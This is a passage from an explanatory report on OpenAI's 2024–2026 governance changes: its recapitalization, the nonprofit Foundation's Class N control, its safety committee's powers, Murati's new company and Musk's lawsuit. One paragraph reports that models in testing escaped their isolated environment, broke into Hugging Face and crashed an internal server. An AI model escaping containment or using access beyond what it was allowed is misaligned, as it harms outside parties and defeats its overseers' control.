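His claim that half of the safety staff had left has a better basis. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had given Fortune the same estimate. It was one former employee's estimate, but the safety teams had clearly lost their most senior people when Sutskever and Leike left.

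### What the three did next

In February 2025 Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company in San Francisco. Zoph and Schulman were on the founding team, and by April McGrew was an adviser. By July the company had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Wanting to run her own company would be enough to explain Murati's resignation, and she may have meant "my own exploration" fairly literally.

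All three were working with the same startup within seven months of leaving "independently of each other". They may have discussed the startup before they resigned, or Murati may have recruited the other two afterwards, as she recruited about thirty people from OpenAI and other companies.

Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By then it had become a PBC and removed the profit cap, so it is hard to believe he left in 2024 because he objected to plans for those changes. He became head of enterprise sales and left again in June, according to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026). McGrew's advisory work suggests that he and Murati stayed on good terms, but it is little evidence of why he left.

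Murati has since expressed a concern that sounds closer to Mowshowitz's. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) describes her first public appearance in 18 months, in June 2026, where she argued that the AI industry had too few structural checks. But her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, is also a PBC, and her vote on board matters outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Its founders' shares also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. It would be strange to set up a company this way if she had left OpenAI to defend a board's power over its chief executive. Her choice makes more sense if she was reacting to having watched a board dismiss its chief executive and almost lose the company.

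## Did the nonprofit lose control of OpenAI in the end?

No, but it kept much less control than it had before. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the company and can stop the company from releasing a model. It no longer manages the business, and the company's directors may weigh shareholders' profits against the mission, except on safety and security. OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's control altogether, but agreed to this compromise after negotiating with two state attorneys general.

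### Who could stop the plan

OpenAI's board could approve the December 2024 proposal by itself, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue the board for misusing a charity's assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She opened a review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after the Reuters report. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. A lawsuit from either state could easily have lasted longer than the two years investors had given OpenAI to restructure.

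Elon Musk had already sued OpenAI in August 2024, asking the court to remove Altman and undo the company's move to for-profit status. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending. A month later, twelve former employees asked her to accept a brief supporting Musk's argument that the mission depended on nonprofit control. Such a brief can persuade a judge, but the former employees had no power to block the restructuring themselves. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, which is why many of OpenAI's critics wrote to the attorneys general.

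### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to what the board had heard from civic leaders and to a "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) published his statement with a letter from Altman to employees. Delaware more bluntly attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The attorneys general probably mattered more than the civic leaders, because only they could sue.

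OpenAI's management may also have had its own reason to like the new plan. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help the company fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk. Not For Private Gain cited that report and noted that companies often use such rights to keep their founders in charge.

Altman's letter mostly defended the parts of the plan that had survived. He wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use OpenAI's products would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually take trillions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, he said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". Five months earlier, OpenAI had cited those investors' interests as a reason to change who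 ran the company.

Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, which was true of who would choose the directors. But as Not For Private Gain objected that month, the directors of a PBC would no longer have a primary duty to the mission. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating over this and over the nonprofit's share of the company.

### How 26% of the shares can appoint the whole board

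OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI, the Foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the holder of Class N can appoint directors, so the Foundation's power to appoint them doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns.

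The Foundation can also remove directors at any time. The company's certificate of incorporation gives other shareholders a weaker version of this power, which does not appear in the memorandum. They can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three members of a nine-person board. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, so they would fail without Microsoft. The Foundation would choose the replacements for any directors they did remove.

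The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes on directors. But the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a change of control, enough time to go to court, but the memorandum gives the state no veto.

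### When the mission must come first

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. In the earlier example of a year of extra safety testing, they would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. On other issues, they balance interests as the directors of any other PBC do.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with the public's. The group has also asked whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed the company's 2026 Pentagon contract.

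The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to SecurityWeek. A board resolution of 15 September 2024, ten days before the Reuters report, sets out those powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

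The attorneys general got regular access to OpenAI but no general right to search its files. California's office can meet senior company executives every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. It can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review any major change that requires notice. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

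This table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison from November 2025, corrected where the two states' documents differ from it:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors; must approve safety decisions and some major changes |
| Mission before profit | Always | No | On safety and security |
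| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | None |
| Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Charter kept, but the promise is not in the certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, with no profits above the caps | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

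According to Not For Private Gain's table, the nonprofit controls only safety decisions and the choice of directors. This slightly understates its power, because it can also block a sale of the company or a change of mission. The group was more generous about the Charter, saying that the attorneys general had required the company to adopt it. Delaware's statement commits the company to using the Charter's principles, but the California memorandum only requires the company to publish them.

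### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. This was more than three times the $150 billion that Mowshowitz had called "way too low" thirteen months earlier, so he was right about the price.

The stake was also worth $100 billion more than the $30 billion reported in January 2025. The reported stake would have been 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation it was seeking at the time of the report. At OpenAI's later valuation of $500 billion, those percentages would have been worth about $96 billion and $44 billion. If the January report was right, at least $34 billion of the increase came from better terms, and the rest from OpenAI's growth.

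In return, the nonprofit lost its right to everything above investors' profit caps. Suppose again that the caps allowed investors and staff to take $500 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $600 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the old rules and would get $156 billion with 26% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $520 billion instead of $1.5 trillion. With these invented figures, the nonprofit is worse off once payouts pass about $676 billion. The real caps are still secret, so outsiders can't calculate the actual break-even point.

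The Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later, makes up for some of this loss. The Foundation gets the shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years, which would make OpenAI worth at least $5 trillion if the number of shares did not fall. The caps would have been most valuable to the nonprofit with that kind of success. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation could receive. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, including when its own committee decides whether a model is safe to release.

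The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably through the warrant. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and said in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the Foundation's larger promise of $25 billion for health and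 for making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable.

### Is the control real?

Ten people sat on the Foundation's board at the start of September 2026, and all of them except Kolter were also directors of the company. If the company's board neglected the mission, those nine would have to recognize this as Foundation directors and dismiss themselves from the company's board. Before 2025 a single board ran everything, but its members had only one duty. Now the nine must balance profit against the mission as company directors and put the mission first as Foundation directors. They must take yearly training on the difference, partly from the company's chief compliance officer.

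Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

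The nonprofit also lost power over AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept the technology off the market for any reason that served humanity. The licence no longer excludes it. The committee can still block an AGI system it considers unsafe, but if the system were safe and its benefits went mostly to a few people, the Foundation's main remedy would be to replace the company's directors.

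The best evidence that the control is real comes from Kolter. In late 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. Under oath in May 2026, he said it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also said nobody had pushed back. That may mean OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive. In the published passage of his testimony, he did not identify the models, so the delays may have come before the recapitalization.

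The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed similar tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident.

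According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next model, in August, which may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model over cybersecurity. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI announced these pauses as its own decisions and has not said whether the committee asked for any of them. The memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt releases, but it is less clear whether the committee could also order a pause in training. That may depend on the unpublished resolution.

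OpenAI released Astra in early September, after finding that its cyber capabilities had reached the critical level, the highest risk level in the company's safety framework. If the committee's approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee must have accepted the release.

The committee also seems understaffed. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was worrying because Taylor chairs both boards, and Kolter's committee exists to check the company's safety work.

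Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. He estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment makes it harder to dismiss the committee as a rubber stamp. But Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, also wrote that joining was not an endorsement and that people should judge OpenAI by results they could verify.

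OpenAI had also promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano would meet Delaware's version of this promise if he stayed off the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

### Musk's defeat and the share listing

Musk's case was the most direct attempt to undo the restructuring after the attorneys general had accepted it. His lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises or whether the restructuring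 served the mission.

Three weeks later, on 8 June, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed paperwork to list its shares on the stock market. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted the company as saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," and reported that OpenAI had not decided on timing. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

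A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Buyers of ordinary shares would still have no vote on appointing directors, and the Foundation would have to approve any change that took away its special rights. But selling new shares would shrink its stake further and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors it supported. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's approval right would survive a listing. The approval right looks more vulnerable, because it depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and almost the same people sit on both boards. They would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.
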